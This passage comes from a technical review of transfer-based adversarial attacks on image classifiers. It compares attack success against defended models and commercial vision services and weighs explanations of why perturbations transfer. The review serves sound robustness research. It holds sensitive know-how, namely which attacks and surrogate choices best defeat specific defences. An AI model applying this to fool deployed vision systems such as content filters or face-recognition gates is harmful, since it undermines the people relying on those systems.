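LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.9% against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training. The next table adds Swin-L, a large transformer that combines adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. The transfer attacks used a wide ResNet with ordinary training as the surrogate.

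| Attack | Access to the target | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Admix | None | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| LGV | None | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Square Attack | Scores for trial images | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | Full | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Transfer attacks find only a small fraction of the adversarial examples that exist within this limit, since AutoAttack finds one for 43.8% of images on the first model. Square Attack, which can test trial images on the target model, succeeds several times as often as any of the pure transfer attacks.

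Even at the larger limit of ε = 16/255, LGV rarely fools robust models. It fools the ordinary ResNet-50 almost every time, but the robust one on only about 15% of images. The 2026 benchmark reports 44.6% for LGV on a different adversarially trained model at the same limit, but this falls to about 9% after correction for the model's error on clean images.

White-box robustness doesn't always predict robustness to transfer attacks. Of the models Djilani and colleagues tested, the second-ranked combines a robust network with an ordinary one to recover some accuracy on clean images. It resists AutoAttack better than almost any other model on the leaderboard, but MI-FGSM, variance tuning and several other black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani's group suspect that the ordinary network is the weakness, because it resembles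 the attacker's surrogates. Among models with the same type of defence, larger ones resisted AutoAttack better, but size hardly affected the success of most transfer attacks.

All the transfer results in the table come from a surrogate with ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks with robust surrogates, which raised the success rate against robust targets by 6.42 percentage points on average. Ghost Networks, which randomly varies one surrogate to imitate many, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. BASES, which attacks an ensemble and uses feedback from the target to weight it, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. But on an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35 points on average.

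Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of 181 models. On ImageNet, the nine attacks raised the error rate of defended models by an average of 1.7 points with ordinary surrogates and 4.4 points with the most robust one. Against ordinary models, the increase was 33.2 points with ordinary surrogates and at most 8.2 with defended ones. On CIFAR-10, variance tuning with Nesterov momentum gained most from a matching surrogate, which increased the error it added to defended models from 3.4 to 17.2 points.

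These surrogates were much more robust than the mildly trained ones that Springer's group found useful against ordinary networks, so the results don't conflict. Fenaux's group report that more robustness brought no further benefit among defended surrogates. They tested ten CIFAR-10 surrogates and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

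Fenaux and colleagues conclude that researchers have severely underestimated transfer attacks by testing defended models only with ordinary surrogates. Better surrogates do increase the damage by a large factor, but on ImageNet, even with the best surrogate, the strongest of the nine attacks raised the defended models' error by only about eight percentage points.

### What happens at four times the usual limit

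Adversarially trained ImageNet models are usually built and tested to resist changes of up to four brightness levels. The 2026 benchmark allows 16, so a successful attack there shows that the defence can fail beyond its intended limit, not within it. A real attacker may well exceed that limit if nobody is likely to inspect the image closely.

Two attacks stand out at this limit. The table gives the benchmark's raw success rates. It includes the rates for iterative FGSM as a rough guide to how many errors would occur anyway.

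| Defence | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
| HGD (denoising) | 5.9% | 17.9% | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP (purification) | 42.3% | 58.5% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure (diffusion purification) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 88.9% | 75.3% |

**Denoising** gives the least protection against OPS. HGD removes the perturbation with a separate network trained to keep the classifier's high-level activations close to those for the clean image. It stops iterative FGSM, but OPS does about as well against HGD as against an undefended VGG-16.

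White-box tests had broken this defence years earlier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports that HGD's accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 75% under the kind of attack its inventors had used and 0% under a stronger one. It calls the difference obscurity, meaning robustness that exists only because the attack failed to find adversarial examples. The paper also describes a common test for defences that clean the image first, in which researchers compute perturbations on the undefended classifier and apply them to the defended one. This is a transfer attack, so a defence can pass simply because the perturbations transfer badly.

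NRP, another cleaning network, defends poorly even against weak attacks. Iterative FGSM succeeds more often against it than against any undefended model except the surrogate. The cleaning may damage some images, but one generator succeeds only 15.3% of the time against NRP, so errors on clean images can't explain most of iterative FGSM's success rate.

**Randomised smoothing** guarantees mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size, usually measured by the L2 norm, will change the label. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 pixel values by 16/255 has an L2 norm of about 24, far larger than the guarantee normally covers, so the attacks' high success rates don't contradict it. If the smoothed classifier gets about 26% of the clean images wrong, OPS makes it misclassify nearly 60% of the images it would otherwise get right, and DRA about 80%.

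**Diffusion purification** adds random noise to an image, which should mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural images, then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The attacks' success rates differ most against DiffPure, a defence of this kind. OPS and DRA defeat it on most images, while no other attack in the benchmark exceeds 58%. OPS computes its gradients on noisy, transformed copies of the image, which may make its perturbations more likely to withstand similar changes by DiffPure.

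DRA does better than OPS against adversarial training and smoothing, but worse against the three cleaning defences. The gradients of its fine-tuned surrogate follow the distribution of the images, and robust models may rely on similar directions. That would be consistent with the advantage robust surrogates have against robust targets. This is a guess, because nobody has compared DRA's gradients with those of the benchmark's defended models.

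The perturbation limit matters greatly for OPS. In tests by Fenaux's group at 4/255, OPS raised the error of defended models by 3.7 points with ordinary surrogates and by about seven with robust ones. In the 2026 benchmark, at 16/255, it adds about 22 points on one adversarially trained model. The models and surrogates also differ, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

### Commercial vision services

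An attacker who wants to fool a commercial service also doesn't know what images its developers trained it on. In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and target are trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks succeed considerably less often without this overlap. They found few attacks designed for surrogates with different training data, although this is the situation closest to attacking a real service.

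Google Cloud Vision also uses different labels from ImageNet. It chooses from tens of thousands and returns only the most likely ones. A perturbation that turns a "beagle" into a "foxhound" on ImageNet may leave the service's answer, "dog", unchanged. Researchers often have to judge for themselves whether an answer is wrong, as Liu's group did when it assessed Clarifai's labels by eye.

In the broadest test, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao and colleagues attacked four commercial platforms in 180 settings, varying the surrogate's design, its training data and the attack algorithm. The attacks did poorly on average, but a suitable combination of the three worked consistently. An attacker therefore needs to know which combination to choose, and the obvious way to find out is to send trial images to the service.

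The Everywhere Attack's results on Google Cloud Vision suggest that newer attacks may do better. But if the attacker's chosen label appears near the bottom of the service's list, it may not matter to a program that reads only the first label. Mao's group also tested the platforms in 2022 or earlier, and the developers may have replaced the models since.

### Predicting whether one image will transfer

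A success rate is measured over a set of images, but an attacker may have only one image and one attempt. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), found that it is almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool a model the attacker has never seen. They concluded that researchers often overstate the practical danger of transfer.

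Experiments by Suya and colleagues show why the surrogate is a poor guide to when to stop an attack. Attacks fooled the surrogate on practically every image within a few steps, but success on the target kept rising long after that, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed much of the possible success. The surrogate's loss was a poor guide too. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogate kept rising until the end of the run.

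How much this uncertainty protects a system depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Suppose an attack transfers on 30% of images and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try ten images, for example to get any one of them past a content filter, has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. But if the attacker must fool a face-recognition gate on the first attempt, the chance is only 30%, and they can't tell in advance whether it will work.

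The argument is also weaker than it was for undefended models. An attacker who uses OPS at ε = 16/255 and always predicts success would be right about 95% of the time on the benchmark's four transformers. The argument still holds for defended models and at smaller values of ε, because success rates there are low.

### Should a defender reveal the defence?

Since attackers do better with a surrogate that matches the target, a defender might gain by not revealing whether a model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to measure this gain. The attacker chooses an ordinary or defended model as the surrogate, and the defender chooses one or the other as the target. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet when attacked using variance tuning with Nesterov momentum.

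| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender reveals the choice, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The defender then does best to use a defended model and accept an error rate of 36.41%. If the choice stays secret, the defender can pick at random, using an ordinary model with probability p. The best p makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

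58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy saves the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, the defender did worse in 11 of 18 cases when the choice was revealed, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from the disclosure on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Fenaux's group see these results as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security.

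The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Having a defence matters far more, since it lowers the error against an informed attacker from 58.16% to 36.41%. In the model, openness also means committing to one type of model every time, so the disadvantage comes from giving up the random choice. In a zero-sum game, a defender could publish the probabilities without losing anything, as long as each draw stayed secret.

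Other disclosures could do much more harm. The game covers only whether a model has a defence, not its design, its training data or the public model it started from (its backbone). Arakelyan's group found that an attacker who knew the target's backbone could do nearly as well as one with full access.

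## Do models share the directions in which they fail?

A perturbation adds the same numbers to the pixels whichever network receives the image, so it can fool two networks only if both are vulnerable to the same direction of change. This is expected when the surrogate and target share a backbone, but harder to explain when the networks have different designs and separately trained weights. Researchers have proposed several geometric explanations but have tested many of them only on small models.

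### Approximate copies of one linear classifier

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues also used their linearity argument to explain transfer. If a network's loss is nearly linear, any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a long enough step in that direction changes the label. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions, and a direction found on one network has a fair chance of fooling another.

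Two networks often choose the same wrong label for an adversarial image. To explain this, Goodfellow's group hypothesised that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from any large sample of the data, so networks that resemble it would make similar mistakes.

To test this, they attacked a deep MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method and gave the images to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network. Softmax regression is linear up to its final probabilities, while the RBF network responds to an image's distance from stored patterns and is strongly nonlinear. On images that the deep network and the shallow model both got wrong, softmax regression chose the deep network's label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

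The 30-point difference supports the hypothesis better than the 84.6% does, because even the RBF network agreed more than half the time. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's label 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as evidence that it is partly linear. But a distorted 4 may look more like a 9 than like any other digit, whatever the model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

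### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu and colleagues found that the loss gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles to each other. They compared the three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet from their transfer tests, and the average cosine between two networks' gradients at the same image ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. If the networks were close copies of one linear classifier, their gradients would point in similar directions, so they concluded that the linear explanation fails on ImageNet.

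The boundaries between labels looked much more alike. In Liu's map of the labels around one photograph, the regions that the five networks labelled correctly had similar outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the other axis, which was a random direction. VGG-16's correct region also had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so a small perturbation that lands in it fools only VGG-16.

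The networks also made similar mistakes. When two of them mislabelled the same adversarial image made using VGG-16, they chose the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Some matches would occur by chance because labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" were common answers to any heavily perturbed image, but this would account for only a percent or two.

### How boundaries can match when gradients don't

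A cosine of 0.02 between the surrogate's and target's gradients is small, but it is about eight times the typical 0.0026 between two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. To first order, a step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss 2% as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient, and the attacker can compensate by taking a longer step.

Liu's one-step attacks used large perturbations, averaging about 23 brightness levels, and reduced the accuracy of other networks to between 7% and 25%. Random noise of the same size left their accuracy between 67% and 86%. Perturbations of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels always fooled the surrogate but left the other networks at least 84% accurate.

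The gradient also describes the loss only at the original image, while the decision boundary may be many brightness levels away. Suppose two networks' losses both rise by 0.1 per level in some direction, and each loss also has its own ripples, which are steep but never change it by more than 0.2. The ripples dominate the gradients, so the two gradients look unrelated. But over 20 levels the shared slope adds 2 to both losses, ten times as much as the ripples can, so the two networks' boundaries lie close together in that direction.

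One of Liu's measurements fits this picture. As a photograph was moved along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label switched between right and wrong several times before it stayed wrong. Ripples would also explain why averaging gradients over nearby images helps transfer, since averaging cancels most of the ripples. But the evidence for matching boundaries comes mainly from one photograph and one plane, and the regions might have similar widths along the random axis only because the networks tolerate similar amounts of noise.

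### Counting shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many adversarial directions two models share. They looked for the largest set of perturbations at right angles to one another, each with an L2 norm of at most ρ and each raising the loss by at least γ, enough to change the label.

Let g be the gradient. To first order, a perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by ρ‖g‖ times the cosine of its angle with g. Each perturbation therefore needs a cosine of at least γ / (ρ‖g‖). For directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with g can't add up to more than 1, so the number of perturbations k satisfies

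k ≤ (ρ‖g‖ / γ)²

The limit is attainable, rounded down to a whole number, by arranging the directions evenly around the gradient. If a step straight along g would raise the loss five times as much as necessary, there are 25 such directions, each with a cosine of 0.2. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, which would give fewer directions for longer perturbations.)

Tramèr's group computed these directions on one MNIST network and tested them on another, with ρ = 5. They also tested random mixtures of the directions, which they scaled to the same length in the fully connected case.

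| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Mixtures that fool the surrogate | Mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The fully connected networks share more than half of the directions, but the convolutional networks, which are closer to real image classifiers, share only about one in seven. The counts depend heavily on the length of the perturbation. An L2 norm of 5 on a 28 × 28 image is an average change of about 46 brightness levels per pixel. According to the formula, halving the norm would leave a quarter as many directions.

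All of these directions also point partly along a single gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used second derivatives to look for a harmful direction at right angles to that gradient, but the best one they found did not change the label. The directions are better described as a wide cone around one harmful direction than as 25 separate weaknesses.

### The distance between boundaries

The same group measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. Starting from a test image, they moved in a fixed direction until the first model's label changed, then found where the second model's label changed along the same line. They did this in three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, an adversarial example, and a random image that the model put in another class.

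For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. For two neural networks in the adversarial direction, the first boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the second was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary should therefore fool the target as well, which fits Szegedy's finding that enlarging the smallest perturbations made them transfer.

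When the target had adversarial training, presumably the early, one-step form, the gap between the two models' boundaries grew to 0.63. The total of 2.27 was still well below the attack's limit of 5. The robust ImageNet models on RobustBench resist most transferred perturbations within 4/255, so their boundaries must differ more from those of ordinary networks. Even on MNIST, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine (SVM). Tramèr's group blamed the SVM implementation.

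### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues found one case in which models share a harmful direction and built another in which they don't. If all accurate but fragile models shared the same harmful directions, a defender could stop transfer attacks only by making the model robust to white-box attacks too.

In the first case, they perturbed handwritten 3s and 7s without using any model. They computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and moved each image along it by an L2 distance of 4 towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. At least one harmful direction therefore comes from the data. They also proved that this direction transfers to a model if the model's internal features preserve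 it well enough. The convolutional network, which was the least affected, did not meet their condition.

For the second case, they changed two pixels in the centre of every image. In 3s, one was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. A quadratic model can therefore identify the digit perfectly from the product of the two pixels, which a linear model can't compute.

Before the change, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of the central product fooled the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

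The task is artificial, since few real photographs contain a perfect two-pixel clue. But Tramèr's group changed the data and kept the same types of model, so the experiment is good evidence that transfer disappeared because the models learned to rely on different things.

### A formula for transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much a transferred perturbation should raise the target's loss. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient and g the target's. With an L2 limit of ρ, the best single step on the surrogate is

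δ = ρ · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

If the target's loss is roughly linear, it rises by

δ · g = ρ · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ρ‖g‖ · cos θ ≤ ρ‖g‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The upper limit on the right is the rise under a white-box attack. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the target's gradient, which measures how fragile the target is, and on the angle. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

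For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (4, 3), the surrogate's gradient is (4, −3) and ρ = 0.1. The white-box step is (0.08, 0.06), which raises the target's loss by 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5. The transferred step is (0.08, −0.06), which raises it by 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.28, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Both rises would double if the target's gradient were doubled, but neither depends on the length of the surrogate's gradient.

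Under an L∞ limit of 0.1, the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient's components. The white-box step (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by 0.7, while the transferred step (0.1, −0.1) raises it by 0.1, which is 0.14 times as much. The cosine is therefore only a rough guide to how well the most common attacks transfer.

The third factor in Demontis's account is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies between training runs on different samples of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the maxima that an attack finds are probably specific to one training run. This factor doesn't appear in the formula, which assumes a single step on a linear loss, but it matters for attacks that take many steps and can end up on such a maximum.

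### Testing the formula

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate samples, and compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of each type of model. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses, and their perturbations transferred better. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients also correlated with how much error transferred perturbations caused in the target, relative to white-box ones.

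Regularisation changes the size of the gradients, their alignment and the variability of the loss at once, so these comparisons can't separate the three causes. The models were also small, with at most two hidden layers in the neural networks.

Liu's ImageNet measurements allow a rough check on larger networks. For each target, the table compares the surrogate whose gradient aligned best with the target's gradient to the other surrogates. It gives accuracies under a one-step attack with an L2 limit, which is the attack the formula describes.

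| Target model | Best-aligned surrogate (cosine) | Target's accuracy, best-aligned surrogate | Target's accuracy, other surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 (0.04) | 19% | 20–25% |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 (0.04) | 13% | 16–25% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 (0.03) | 11% and 13% | 15–17% |
| GoogLeNet | VGG-16 (0.02) | 7% | 12–14% |

For VGG-16, all four cosines were 0.02. In the other four cases, the best-aligned surrogate was also the best one to attack with, although every cosine was tiny and some of the differences were only one or two images out of 100. Under Liu's attack with many steps, the same pattern held for three of the four targets and failed on ResNet-50 by a single image.

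Alignment therefore seems to predict which surrogate will work best. An attacker can't use this directly, because computing the cosine requires the target's gradient.

### Does flatness cause transfer?

Some attacks search for flat maxima, images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss on the surrogate. The best evidence that flatness matters for transfer comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, which introduced MEF and compared nine gradient-based attacks. It measured flatness by the slope and the standard deviation of the loss around the adversarial example. Flatness correlated very strongly with transfer, and the standard deviation was the better predictor.

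But nine attacks are a small sample, and they differ in more than flatness. They range from MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step, to attacks that sample many nearby points. The extra sampling could improve both flatness and transfer without one causing the other. A direct test would compare perturbations that have the same loss on the surrogate and require the same computation, but differ in flatness.

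Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the belief that flatter adversarial examples must transfer better. They write the target's loss as the surrogate's loss plus a difference D, and derive an upper bound on the average of D² over attacked images. The bound has three parts:

- how much the two models differ on the clean images, in both their losses and their gradients
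- the squared length of the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example
- the size of the surrogate's second derivatives there.

Flatness can reduce the last two parts of the upper bound but not the first, so Fan and colleagues conclude that a flat maximum doesn't guarantee transfer. This is a modest result, since an upper bound with several parts can't show that flatness fails to help. They also argue that the first part, which measures the difference between the models' gradients, is usually small because models with similar losses have similar gradients. Liu's near-zero cosines suggest otherwise, since the difference between two nearly orthogonal gradients is small only if both are short.

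Their own attack raises the surrogate's loss while reducing a stand-in for the bound, and it averages 90% success against transformers. For a given surrogate and perturbation size, an attacker can change only the bound's derivative terms at the adversarial example, so the attack searches for flat regions and its success is not evidence against flatness.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a later bound of similar form. The attacker's failure on the target is at most the sum of three terms: failure on the surrogates, sharpness, and the discrepancy between surrogates and targets. Flatness helps if the attacker also keeps the discrepancy small.

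Flatness alone is not enough, because a clean image that a network classifies with near certainty also lies in a very flat region, with almost no loss and almost no gradient, and it does not fool the network. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that an attack must keep the loss high as well as flat, which is hard to do.

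Measuring flatness is difficult too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe regions where the loss barely changes right around the adversarial example but changes sharply slightly farther away. If the loss is 5.0 at the example, 4.9 one brightness level away and 1.0 three levels away, sampling only within one level will make the region appear flat. Their attack combines the largest change in loss with the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, and they report that it beats six earlier attacks.

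To link flatness to transfer, Zhang and colleagues also show that attacks succeed more often on models whose loss they raise more. This is almost true by definition, because a high loss means the model gives the correct label a low probability.

The evidence of a causal effect is better for the smoothness of the surrogate itself, which affects every image and not just the end point of one attack. When researchers trained surrogates to be smoother without altering the training images, the resulting perturbations transferred better. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that a locally rough loss surface harms transfer, and Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on transfer from smoothness and gradient similarity in 2021.

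### Interaction between pixel changes

Another explanation is that perturbations transfer better when the changes they make to different pixels interact less. If changing pixel A alone raises the loss by 0.2, changing pixel B alone raises it by 0.3, and changing both raises it by 0.9, the extra 0.4 is the interaction between the two changes. Djilani and colleagues list this explanation among ten leading theories of transfer. The original test used PGD at ε = 16/255 against convolutional networks.

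The idea is plausible because another network may respond to A and B separately but not to the particular combination. It also overlaps with smoothness. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the interaction between changes δᵢ and δⱼ is approximately

Hᵢⱼ · δᵢ · δⱼ

so a surrogate with small second derivatives tends to produce weak interactions. A correlation between weak interactions and transfer might therefore reflect the smoothness of the loss, with no separate effect of interaction.

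Djilani and colleagues chose the translation attack, which blurs the gradient, to represent this theory, with mixed results. At ε = 16/255, it fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 15.6% of images, compared with 10.5% for MI-FGSM. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, it did worse than MI-FGSM, succeeding on 83.5% of images compared with 88.8%. Blurring changes more than the interactions, so neither result tests the theory directly.

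Tramèr's task with the two central pixels is a clearer counterexample to the strong version of the claim. In a linear model, changes to different pixels don't interact in their effect on the score, yet perturbations computed on the linear model failed to fool the quadratic one, which relied on the product of the two central pixels.

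## Do models share the same fragile features?

In Tramèr's task with the two central pixels, perturbations stopped transferring because the two models relied on different patterns. Ordinary image classifiers may instead learn many of the same patterns from similar photographs. If they do, and a small change to the pixels can reverse some of those patterns, one perturbation should fool many classifiers.

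### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a definition and an experiment. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that computes a number from an image, so it need not be a single activation. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

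average of y · f(x) > 0

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is also robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation δ within the limit:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose f is +1 or −1 on every unaltered image and matches the label on 80% of them, so the average of y · f(x) is 0.6. If an attacker can move f by only 0.1, the average stays at 0.5 or more and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move f by 1, the average can fall to −0.4, and the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class.

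Ordinary training does not penalise a model for using fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose images follow normal distributions, and a simple version with two independent pixels illustrates the problem. The first pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first pixel alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and the second 98%. The most accurate linear score, x₁ + 40x₂, classifies almost 99% correctly.

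An average image of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 cuts the score to −3 and changes the label, while the same change to the first pixel would cut it only to 4.8. A classifier trained on a new sample of images would learn roughly the same weights, so the same perturbation would fool it too.

### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on almost nothing else:

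1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Perturb every training image slightly so that this classifier gives it a chosen label t.
3. Replace the image's true label with t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Nearly all the labels in the new training set would look wrong to a person. In one version, the group chose t at random for each image. In the other, they used the next class in the list as t, so every cat in CIFAR-10 was labelled "deer". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

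| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lowest figure is the most informative. A network that learned from the shifted set to recognise cats by their shape would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also apply to unaltered photographs.

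The random version is weaker evidence, because a perturbation towards "deer" may also add a faint trace of a visible deer. With random labels, the original image's visible features don't counteract that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on such a set. In the shifted version, the robust features point to the wrong label, so this leak can't explain the result.

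Ilyas and colleagues then linked such features to transfer. They made a shifted training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five network designs on it. The better a design then scored on ordinary test images, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained network of that design. This would be expected if perturbations transfer to networks that pick up the same fragile features. But five designs are few, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might score high on both measures.

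### Perturbations with nothing to teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without useful features. The method needs the network under attack, f, and ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. It changes the pixels to lower

J(f, x, t) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x, y)

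The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label y. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Transfer means that a newly trained network, not one of the ten, gives the chosen label. The last two columns come from repeating the experiment with shifted labels.

| Perturbation | Success on f | Transfer | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
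|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool f almost every time but hardly ever transfer. A network trained on the perturbed, mislabelled pictures learns nothing from the perturbations. It learns what a person would learn from those pictures, and calls cats deer. Even with PGD, the network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation in this test. With perturbations limited by their L2 norm, it followed the perturbation more often, scoring 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. How much a network learns from fragile features therefore depends on how the attacker makes the perturbation.

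Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are about −1 or +1, so a simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training after one pass through the data left it robust, so the weakness in this task came from overfitting.

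Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their comparison of learning and transfer, and the new point fell on the existing trend.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that matches it on all natural images, so every dataset has non-robust features in the formal sense. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that a precise definition was still missing. But the experiment with shifted labels doesn't depend on one, and neither does the finding that perturbations without useful content failed to transfer.

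### How common are the bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations with shifted labels reached 33.4% accuracy, while those trained on non-transferring ones reached 7.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The paper then estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each kind of perturbation.

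For each network under attack, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how far a perturbation moved the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. A fraction near zero means the other networks hardly respond, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks with a fraction below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

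| ε | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, bugs are common among small perturbations but nearly vanish at a perturbation size of 8/255. This is one reason the smallest successful perturbations transfer badly. It can't be the only one, because Szegedy's group made some of theirs transfer just by scaling them up.

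The measure is somewhat circular. Crawford and colleagues identify useful features by whether similar networks respond, so the table can't prove that useful features cause transfer. A fraction above 0.1 also doesn't mean the other networks are fooled.

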